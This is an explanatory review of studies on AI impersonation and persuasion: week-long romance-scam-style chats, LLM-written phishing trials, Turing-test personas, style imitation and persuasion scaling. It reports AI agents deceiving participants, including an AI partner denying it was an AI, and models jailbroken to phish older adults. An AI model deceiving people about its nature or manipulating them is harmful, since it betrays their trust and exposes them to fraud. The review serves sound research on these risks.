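An impostor who writes doesn't need to imitate a voice and can keep up the deception for weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI partner could win people's trust over a week of text messages and then get them to comply with a request.

### A week of messages

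The 22 participants, mostly from a university community, had volunteered for a study of how people form relationships online. Each messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a plan based on the playbooks of romance-baiting (or "pig butchering") scams. The plan was a short, platonic version of the grooming that Whitty's interviewees described.

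On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI partner succeeded with 46% of participants (presumably 10 people) and the human partner with 18% (presumably 4). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

Since everyone received both requests, a fair test looks only at the people who obeyed one partner and not the other. If the two partners were equally effective, each of these people would be as likely to have obeyed the human as the AI, like a coin toss. The p-value then depends on how many people obeyed both:

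| Obeyed both | Obeyed only the AI | Obeyed only the human | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate significantly higher than the human's. By this test, the difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI.

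The evidence on trust is stronger. In questionnaires at the end of the week, participants gave the AI partner higher overall trust scores than the human partner (p = 0.007), and the gap was clearest for emotional trust. They also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the human.

The AI may have won mostly because it gave participants more attention. It was available all day, while the human partners chatted as part of their normal work at a university. Those partners had six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence, so they might have done better. Another 10 people enrolled but dropped out for lack of time or interest, and they may have been harder to win over.

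Installing an app resembles one step in the real fraud, where the victim installs a fake trading platform. But the apps were free and participants knew they were taking part in a university study, so the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would have handed over money. The two partners also used different pretexts. The human suggested a puzzle game and the AI suggested a productivity tool, which may simply have sounded more useful.

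An AI system that never asked for money could still do most of a scam operation's work. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and building trust, and senior staff took over to extract the money. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper.

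### Phishing emails and what a click shows

Most trials of written impersonation use phishing emails, which appear to come from a trustworthy sender and try to get the recipient to open a link or give up information. An early trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method.

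A year later, the AI did as well as the experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, emailed 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. A generic email got clicks from 12% of its recipients, while emails by experts and by AI each got clicks from 54%. When a person corrected the AI's work, its rate rose only to 56%. The estimate of four cents per message comes from this trial.

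The two trials are a poor measure of progress. The AI's rate rose, but the experts' rate fell by at least 15 points, presumably because different people received different emails. The 2024 comparison also gave the AI an advantage, because its agent tailored each email to the recipient, while the experts sent a single invitation to join a research project to their whole group of about 25. With groups that small, either the AI or the experts could truly be ahead by more than 25 points.

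A much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), gave a human writer the same facts as the AI. The team emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training, after warning them that a phishing exercise was coming. The AI's personalised emails got clicks from 10% of recipients. Emails by a phishing researcher, who spent about seven minutes on each, got clicks from 24 of 99 recipients (24.2%, with an interval of about 17% to 34%), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

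The AI emails came from small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) running on the researchers' own hardware. A larger model might have closed some of the gap. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is probably much larger, and its emails matched the experts', but the two trials also differ in almost every other way.

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost triples the click rate, since generic emails got only about 4%. But most of the generic emails went to people with no information online, who seem to click less often whatever they receive. Among people who did have information online, the generic emails got between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the group and the email, with an average of about 5.9%. The personalised emails got clicks from 10.4% of the people they reached, so the like-for-like ratio is

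10.4% / 5.9% = about 1.8

Personalisation probably does help, but it doesn't quite double the rate.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked on one. Among the twelve was an 85-year-old retired doctor who had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. None of the volunteers received emails written by people, so the trial can't show whether the AI did better or worse than a human fraudster.

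In the trial, Meta's model got 8 clicks from 91 emails, Grok got 3 from 83, and Claude got 1 from 22. DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 got none. These results are poor evidence about the models, because each wrote different emails, and zero clicks from 33 emails is compatible with a true click rate of up to about 10%.

| Trial | Recipients | Generic email | AI email | Email by human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
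| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 older adults | – | 11% | – |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 university staff | about 4% | 10% | 24% |

These trials all measured clicks, which are weaker evidence than payments. Someone who clicks may just be curious, or may believe the email for only a few seconds, and can still back out when a page asks for a password or card number. Pressing 1 in the Arizona calls was a similar first step, and fewer than half of those who did were possibly tricked. That ratio can't be used to convert a click rate into a loss rate, because clicking takes less commitment than staying on a call. For an employer, though, one click can be serious even if the employee pays nothing, since it may let an attacker into the network.

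### Passing for some human

An AI posing as an ordinary stranger in a chat only has to seem human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested whether AI systems could do this in 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. The table shows how often judges chose the AI as the person.

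| System | Told only to convince the judge | Also told to adopt a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% (50 of 141) | 73% (185 of 254) |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 38% (47 of 123) | 56% (139 of 247) |

Judges who couldn't tell the AI from the human would pick the AI as the human half the time. When GPT-4.5 used the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture, judges picked it much more often than the actual human. Without the persona, judges usually picked the actual human over either model.

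The instruction made more difference than the choice of model. With only the plain instruction, the results would have shown no real difference between GPT-4.5 and Llama and suggested that neither could pass. Comparisons of models of different sizes have the same problem, because a model that is able to pass may still fail without a good instruction. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5, so we can't attribute its lead over Llama with the persona instruction to size.

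Wide knowledge can reveal that a model isn't human. Judges were among the most accurate when they picked a witness as human because the witness didn't know something. In the week-long chats, doubts usually arose from the AI partner's wide knowledge. A larger model may therefore have more knowledge to conceal, although the models were instructed, as part of their persona, not to show off. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that people had more trouble telling human discussions from Llama 3 70B's than from GPT-4o's, so the model that is stronger overall isn't always more humanlike.

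Students who judged fellow students were somewhat better than the online participants at identifying the human. They mistook GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 69% of games, compared with 76% for the online participants. For Llama with the persona, the figures were 45% and 65%. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could ask about things they had in common, such as slang or places to eat on campus. A parent or colleague of the person being impersonated has far more shared experience to ask about.

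### Passing for a particular person

To pass for a particular person, a system has to match what the reader remembers of that person's style and history. *IMPersona* (2025) tested imitations of individuals on people who knew them. The best system, which had extra training and a memory to draw on, passed 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the best system that relied on instructions alone.

*Who are you?* (2026) tested a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's digital messages. Judges chose the system over the author's friends in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the author over the system in 13 of 20. The system therefore beat the author in 35% of rounds, with an interval of about 18% to 57%, so it may have been as convincing as the author or much less so.

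Other researchers have used software to judge imitations of writing style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how six models imitated 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model read three of a person's reviews and wrote a new one about a different type of product. A program then measured the distance between texts, which is 1 minus the kind of similarity score that engineers use for cloned voices.

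Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people 0.37. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below 0.265.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The imitations by models other than Gemini were on average further from the target's style than another customer's review would have been.

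Gemini did well mostly by copying. Around 700 of its sentences were identical to ones in the reviews it had read, compared with 58 identical sentences between different reviews by the same person. Telling it not to copy made little difference. An impostor might not mind copying, since the sentences really are in the person's style, but it works only if the person has already written something that suits the new request.

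These results don't show that a fake email from the boss would fail, because software may notice things a busy colleague would miss. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) also found that GPT-4o's imitations of individuals didn't get past programs that check authorship. But Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time.

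There is little evidence that larger models imitate individuals better. GPT 5.2 and the more expensive GPT 5.2 Pro both scored zero, so their scores can't show a difference between them. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, did about as well as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The models did better when given a few examples of the person's writing, and they imitated news articles and emails better than blog and forum posts. Their better results on emails are a concern because emails are what an impostor is most likely to need.

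Model size might matter more when the person being imitated has published a lot of writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that two recent models could name the author of 58% to 61% of texts by writers they rated as very familiar, but only 1% to 4% of texts by unfamiliar writers. They could also imitate the writers they recognised, but a model judged the imitations, so it is unclear whether they would fool a human reader. Larger models generally remember more of their training text, so they may be better at imitating a well-known chief executive, but probably not someone who has published little.

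### What an agent adds

An agent can look up facts about a target, remember earlier exchanges and respond when the target has doubts. It is hard to say how much each of these abilities adds. The closest thing to a measurement is the improvement from 25% to 44% in *IMPersona*, but it combines the effects of memory and extra training.

Agents were already fairly good at researching targets in 2024. The agent Heiding and colleagues used found accurate and useful information on 88% of participants and described the wrong person in only 4% of cases. Its task was made easier because participants had given their university and field when they signed up. Doing the same research and writing by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target. In the groups that received AI emails, about 40% of those who explained their reaction said personal details had made them trust the message, compared with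 about 20% in the group that received experts' emails.

More facts don't necessarily make a better email. Czybik and colleagues grouped people by how much the system had found about them. Personalised emails got clicks from 12.7% of the group with the least information, 12.1% of the middle group and only 6.3% of the group with the most. Generic emails got clicks from 5.3% to 5.6% of that last group, so personalisation added at most one percentage point. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details. People who are prominent online may also be warier of unexpected emails. A stronger model might make better use of the facts. In a small side trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models had.

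The details also have to be right. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails used one of four levels of detail, from only the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the rating for convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of saying they would click by 28%. From the lowest level to the highest, the odds therefore rose by a factor of

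1.28 × 1.28 × 1.28 = about 2.1

But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants had supplied the facts themselves and knew the emails were fake. An agent that has to find the facts online would make more mistakes, although its targets would be less wary.

In the week-long chats, the agent forgot one participant's name and introduced itself again to someone it already knew, but people accepted the excuse that it was being forgetful. One participant asked whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed its denial. Gressel and colleagues then put similar questions to three commercial models instructed to stay in character. In 300 attempts, none admitted to being an AI.

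Even so, when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which one. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight. Hindsight can explain the participants' confidence but not their accuracy, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The conversations must have contained clues that participants had explained away or had no reason to look for.

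## Persuasion experiments across models of different size

The impersonation trials that compared language models used models that differ in much more than size. Two very large experiments on political persuasion offer better evidence about the effect of size, because they measured how much models of different sizes changed people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford led both.

### One message from each of 24 models

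In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write messages of roughly 200 words, each arguing for a position on one of ten American political issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. Each model wrote three messages per issue, 720 in total. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults each received one issue at random. About 75% of them read a model's message, 5% read one by a person, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with the position on their issue from 0 to 100. A model's effect is the average rating among people who read its messages minus the average among people who read nothing.

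Twenty-two of the models had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues trained these on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions, so differences in post-training can't explain the results. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, came with their developers' own post-training. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed each had 300 billion parameters and checked that larger values gave similar results.

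On average, a message moved its readers by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, with a gain of 1.26 points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. A tenfold increase is 2.303 of these units, so the fitted line is

effect = a + 2.9 × log₁₀(parameters)

where a is a constant. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase adds 2.9 (1.5 to 4.3).

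A gain of 2.9 points is half the average effect, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The line predicts a gap of

2.9 × log₁₀(300/7) = 4.7 points

between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion. But when the researchers compared models directly, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. Either that small model did unusually well, or the line is too steep at the top.

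None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which an earlier study had already found to be persuasive.

### Is there a ceiling?

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried several curves that bend. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which rises and then levels off. The table compares it with the straight line and a power law, which gets steeper on a logarithmic axis. AIC measures fit but penalises complicated curves, and lower is better. To calculate the prediction error, they left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others.

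| Curve | AIC | Prediction error (points) | Predicted gain from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 187,906 | 1.40 | 1.25 points |
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis | 187,915 | 1.47 | about 5.8 points |
| Power law | 187,917 | 1.51 | up to about 5 points |

The 5.8-point prediction comes from the slope above, which the researchers estimated by a slightly different method, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

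The log-logistic curve fits better by AIC, and by a wider margin if the two commercial models have 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest. But the curves' prediction errors differ by only about a tenth of a point, while their predictions for much larger models differ by a factor of four or more. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the comparison of curves. The results make it plausible that persuasiveness is approaching a ceiling, but they don't establish it.

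The paper puts the ceiling at about 12 points. The same number appeared in the preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, whose main text reports only the straight line, which has no ceiling. So the 12 points probably describe roughly how well the best models did, rather than a limit on what a message can achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a model trained to persuade might exceed 12 points.

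### Why the size effect disappeared

To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored each message out of 3, with one point each for being readable, staying on topic, and arguing its assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 agreed with their scores 96% of the time, so it then scored every message. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody, while the two commercial models got full marks.

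After adjusting for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. None of the other features tested, such as length, reading difficulty or emotional language, predicted persuasiveness.

A simplified example shows how an effect can disappear like this. Suppose that only usable messages persuade anyone, so that

effect = share of messages that are usable × effect of a usable message

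Suppose a usable message moves readers by 8 points and an unusable one has no effect. A small model that writes usable messages 60% of the time then has an average effect of 4.8 points, and a large model whose messages are all usable has an effect of 8. The large model seems 3.2 points more persuasive, but the two are equally persuasive if we compare only their usable messages. Adjusting for the score is roughly equivalent to making that comparison.

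On this account, size helps only until a model can reliably write a sensible paragraph. Small models have improved a lot since 2024, so the same experiment might now find a smaller effect of size.

But the evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Size and coherence rose together across the 24 models, which makes their effects hard to separate. A model that makes fewer mistakes may also choose better arguments, and the score doesn't measure that. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the finding is consistent with coherence being the cause.

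### Conversations with 19 models

A scam caller or an online "partner" can respond to what the target says, which a single message can't do. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested persuasion in conversation. Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The three experiments had 76,977 participants but 42,357 individuals, because many people took part more than once. People rated their agreement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is again the difference from a control group.

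Talking to a model persuaded people more than reading a message it had written, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

This time the researchers measured scale by training compute. For the models with published details, their compute figures match the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. Compute therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as model size, so a smaller model can rank above a larger one.

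| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 billion | 4 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Llama 3 8B is the smallest of these four but took twice as much compute as Qwen1.5-14B. The two largest are almost the same size, yet one took five times as much compute as the other. For the commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues had to use outside estimates. Their figure for GPT-4.5, for example, relies on industry insiders who estimate that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

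### Ten and a hundred times the compute

Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The fitted line is

effect = a + b × log₁₀(scale), with b = 1.59

The constant a cancels out when we compare two models on the same line:

gain from 10 times the scale = 1.59 × log₁₀(10) = 1.59 points

gain from 100 times the scale = 1.59 × log₁₀(100) = 3.18 points

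(The paper gives 3.19, presumably because it used an unrounded slope.) Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of the leading models at 10.6 points. The next table adds the predicted gains to that figure, using the slopes for all the models together and for two groups of them.

| Models used to fit the line | Gain per tenfold increase | Effect at 10 times the compute | Effect at 100 times the compute |
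|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Identical post-training | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) | 10.9 | 11.2 |

The second row is the best test of scale because Hackenburg and colleagues trained these models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. A larger model therefore couldn't do better just because its developer had put more work into its post-training. Commercial models don't allow this comparison. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although those two probably took about 5 and 12 times as much compute to train. This could mean that scale stops helping among the largest models, or that OpenAI's post-training made GPT-4o unusually persuasive.

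Even in the second row, compute isn't the only difference between the models, because the Llama and Qwen models were trained on different text. The largest model in that group, Llama 3 405B, was trained with less than a tenth of Grok-3's estimated compute, so we can learn little about the leading models from the line unless it continues well beyond the data.

Like any line of this kind, it can count as diminishing returns or as a steady gain. Starting from a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the first extra 1.59 points cost another 9 × 10²⁶ operations, and the next 1.59 points cost 9 × 10²⁷. But suppose a developer multiplies its compute by four every year (an invented rate). The effect then rises by

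1.59 × log₁₀(4) = 0.96 points a year

every year, with no slowdown. The first study shows how much depends on the choice of words. Its preprint announced a "log scaling law" and the published version "diminishing returns", but the slope in both is 1.26.

The two studies' slopes are also closer than they seem. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold. Based on the conversation study's slope, the predicted gain is 3.2 points, close to the message study's 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If the amount of text stays the same, compute rises only tenfold and the predicted gain is 1.6 points.

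### Post-training, instructions and personal details

Several changes that don't require a larger model made as much difference as a tenfold increase in scale, or more.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| 10 times the compute (predicted) | 1.59 |
| 100 times the compute (predicted) | 3.19 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Reward model, two Llama models | 2.32 |
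| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

The largest gain came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. If the two versions differ only in post-training, as Hackenburg and colleagues assume, the update was worth as much as multiplying compute by

10^(3.50/1.59) = about 160

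OpenAI hasn't published enough about the update to confirm this assumption or to show which part of the training made the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training designed for persuasion. Training models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations hardly helped. Adding a reward model worked better. This second model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising one.

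The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that this help raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had taken about 50 times as much compute. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few computing resources could build a highly persuasive system. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the system they tested relied on a large model for every reply. A small reward model might work as well, but they didn't test one.

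Persuasiveness also depended on the model's instructions, which the researchers assigned at random from a set of eight. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction. Two techniques popular with campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

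Personalisation added less than half a point. In some conversations the model knew the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in others it also knew their age, politics and education. No method of using these details added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the much larger British experiments, where conversation increased persuasion.

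These results may be weak evidence about personal details in scams, where the details serve a different purpose. Knowing that someone is a 50-year-old conservative might slightly improve an argument about taxes, while knowing their manager's name helps an impostor pass for a colleague.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most successful conditions at 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

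### More persuasive, less accurate

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84, where 1 is perfect).

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 points | down 12.5 points |
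| Reward model, two Llama models | 2.32 points | down 2.2 points |
| Instruction to use facts, GPT-4o (March 2025) | positive, size varies by model | 62%, against 78% with other instructions |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.26 points (not significant) | up 4.9 points |

Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. This pattern did not hold among commercial models. In one experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

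The number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are true. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. If we take these counts as 25 and 10, accurate claims roughly doubled, from about 8 to 15 or 16, and inaccurate ones rose from about 2 to 9 or 10.

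False claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but the model became no more persuasive (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, which could be due to chance). The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. However, this test increased false claims only slightly, and all of them concerned public policy. The experiment didn't test lies about who is speaking, which are central to impersonation.

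### Small models against large ones

In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Singh, Singla and colleagues trained a small model to out-persuade much larger ones. They collected about 1.6 million pairs of similar tweets that companies had posted within 45 days of each other, where one tweet got many more likes than the other. They then trained Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, on tasks that included rewriting the weaker tweet to be more like the stronger one.

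A separate model judged the rewritten tweets, and Singh and colleagues turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. Training raised Vicuna's rating from 877 to 1304, compared with 1202 for GPT-4. The expected win rate against GPT-4 is

1 / (1 + 10^((1202 − 1304)/400)) = about 64%

But the judge was another copy of Vicuna, which the team had trained to predict likes by the same method and on data that included the test tweets. It may well favour text written by such a similar model. Likes also don't measure changes in belief, let alone obedience. The paper shows that training can make a small model much better at a narrow task, but it is weak evidence that the small model would persuade people better than GPT-4. The Llama result above is more convincing because people's own opinions changed, even though a large reward model helped produce that result.

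In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had Qwen1.5 models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters argue with one another while playing invented characters. The persuader's size made almost no difference, and the largest persuader did slightly worse than the smallest when the audience was the smallest model. The size of the audience model mattered more. The model with 7 billion parameters changed its answers most, while the one with 14 billion hardly changed its answers.

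No people took part in these arguments, so the results can't show whether larger models are better at persuading people. Roy's measure also counts any change in the audience model's answers, even one away from the persuader's position, so a model that confused its audience could score as well as one that convinced it. In the conversation study, where the audience was human, larger models with identical post-training were more persuasive.

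### From political opinions to obeying an impostor

There appears to be no published curve relating a language model's size to its success at impersonating someone or defrauding people. The closest recent work compares models without isolating size. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) reports 18,648 simulated scam conversations in English and Chinese, with eight models playing both scammer and victim. About a fifth of the conversations involved a fake acquaintance or a fake police or government officer. Success rates from such simulations have the same weakness as Roy's, because a model playing the victim has no savings to lose and doesn't fear arrest as a person might.

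Evidence on separate skills, such as voice cloning and style imitation, is also thin. Larger speech models often clone voices better, but not consistently. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) notes that in the *IMPersona* study even large models imitated individuals' writing style poorly when they had only examples to copy. Anyone predicting how model size affects impersonation therefore has to extrapolate from political persuasion, which may lead them to overestimate or underestimate the effect.

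The political results may overstate how much model size helps an impostor, who often needs very little argument. The pay-office calls in Arizona used a fixed recording, and they worked because the institution was familiar and the pretext fit. A small model can write that script. Larger models also seem to persuade partly by supplying more facts, but an impostor posing as a bank clerk would probably sound odd making 25 factual claims in nine minutes. In a chat, too much knowledge can even reveal that the writer is a model. If larger models write more persuasive messages mostly because they are more coherent, a two-sentence scam text should reach its maximum persuasiveness with a smaller model than a political essay needs.

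A live impostor, however, has to do things that the political experiments didn't test. The automated caller that Figueiredo and colleagues built on GPT-4 Turbo invented the chief executive's name, and the deception failed. A larger model might make fewer such mistakes, find more accurate details beforehand and stay consistent for longer. Gressel and colleagues found that an AI partner won more emotional trust than a human one over a week, without trying to change anyone's opinion. If larger models are better at winning trust, a nine-minute discussion of housing policy wouldn't show it. The consent form in the conversation study also told people that they might be talking to an AI, so the models gained nothing from being able to pass for human.

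A shift in average opinion is also a different kind of quantity from a success rate. Suppose that trust in a caller follows a normal distribution and that people obey only if their trust is above some threshold. If a larger model raises everyone's trust by a tenth of a standard deviation, then

1% obeying becomes 1.3%

20% obeying becomes 22.9%

The first change is only 0.3 percentage points, but the offender's takings rise by 30%. A small average effect can therefore matter a lot when success is rare. The example assumes that the larger model raises trust, but nobody has measured whether it does.

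Even among political issues, the effect of size varied widely. In the message study, the slope had a standard deviation of 0.87 across issues, in the same units as the average of 1.26. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about 95% of issues would have a gain per tenfold increase between

(1.26 − 1.96 × 0.87) × 2.303 = −1.0 points

and

(1.26 + 1.96 × 0.87) × 2.303 = +6.8 points

The average slope is therefore a poor guide to how model size affects persuasion on another political issue, and presumably a worse guide to how it affects scam calls that impersonate a bank.

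Model size probably matters little for a short scripted scam and more for a long, improvised one. Researchers could test this by giving models of different sizes the same post-training and having each play an impostor, first from a fixed script and then in live conversation.

### Why the same size means less each year

Suppose that such an experiment found a clear curve. It would still go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of a model of a given size. In the fitted line, better training raises the constant a. The scale that a model needs to reach some target effect is

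scale needed = 10^((target − a) / b)

With b = 1.59, each 1.59-point increase in a lets a model reach the same persuasiveness at a tenth of the scale. A rule that covers only models above a certain size would then miss smaller models that have become just as persuasive. Singh and colleagues make a similar criticism of laws that rely on training compute.

Similarly, the cost of reaching a given level of performance in other abilities has fallen steeply, partly because smaller models now match older large ones and partly because chips have become cheaper and software more efficient. We can't assume that the cost of persuading someone has fallen at the same rate. But a cheaper model would help an offender even if it persuaded no more people, as the estimates for AI voice calls suggest.

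Model size is also often unknown. Singh and colleagues describe Llama 3 70B as much smaller than GPT-3.5, while the *Science* paper lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at roughly 20 billion parameters. If that figure is right, the result that Singh and colleagues present as a smaller model beating a larger one was actually a larger model beating a smaller one.

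## Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments and other developers' tests

The political experiments measured changes of opinion, which cost participants nothing. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind told the company's Gemini 3 Pro model to manipulate people, then gave those people a chance to back their opinions with money. They tested only one model, so their results can't show whether larger models manipulate people better.

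### Three subjects, three countries and three groups

The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working sites in Britain (3,590), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). In each country, Akbulut and colleagues ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. The policy questions were about national issues, such as whether India should replace its farm subsidies with cash payments. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects.

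Participants marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and marked it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to learn in one of three ways:

- reading six cards that favoured one side
- chatting with a model that had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side, but had instructions not to invent facts or deceive them
- chatting with a model that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques

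Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation with the model adds beyond the effect of reading biased material. No group talked to a person, so the study has no human baseline.

### Efficacy and propensity

Efficacy is how much more often beliefs or behaviour changed after a conversation than after reading the cards. People who began on the opposite side from the model counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who began neutral or on the model's side had to move at least half of the remaining distance. If the model was arguing for a policy, someone who started at 60 had to reach

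60 + (100 − 60)/2 = 80

Efficacy doesn't distinguish tricks from good arguments, since a participant who changed sides because of an accurate fact counts the same as one who changed out of guilt.

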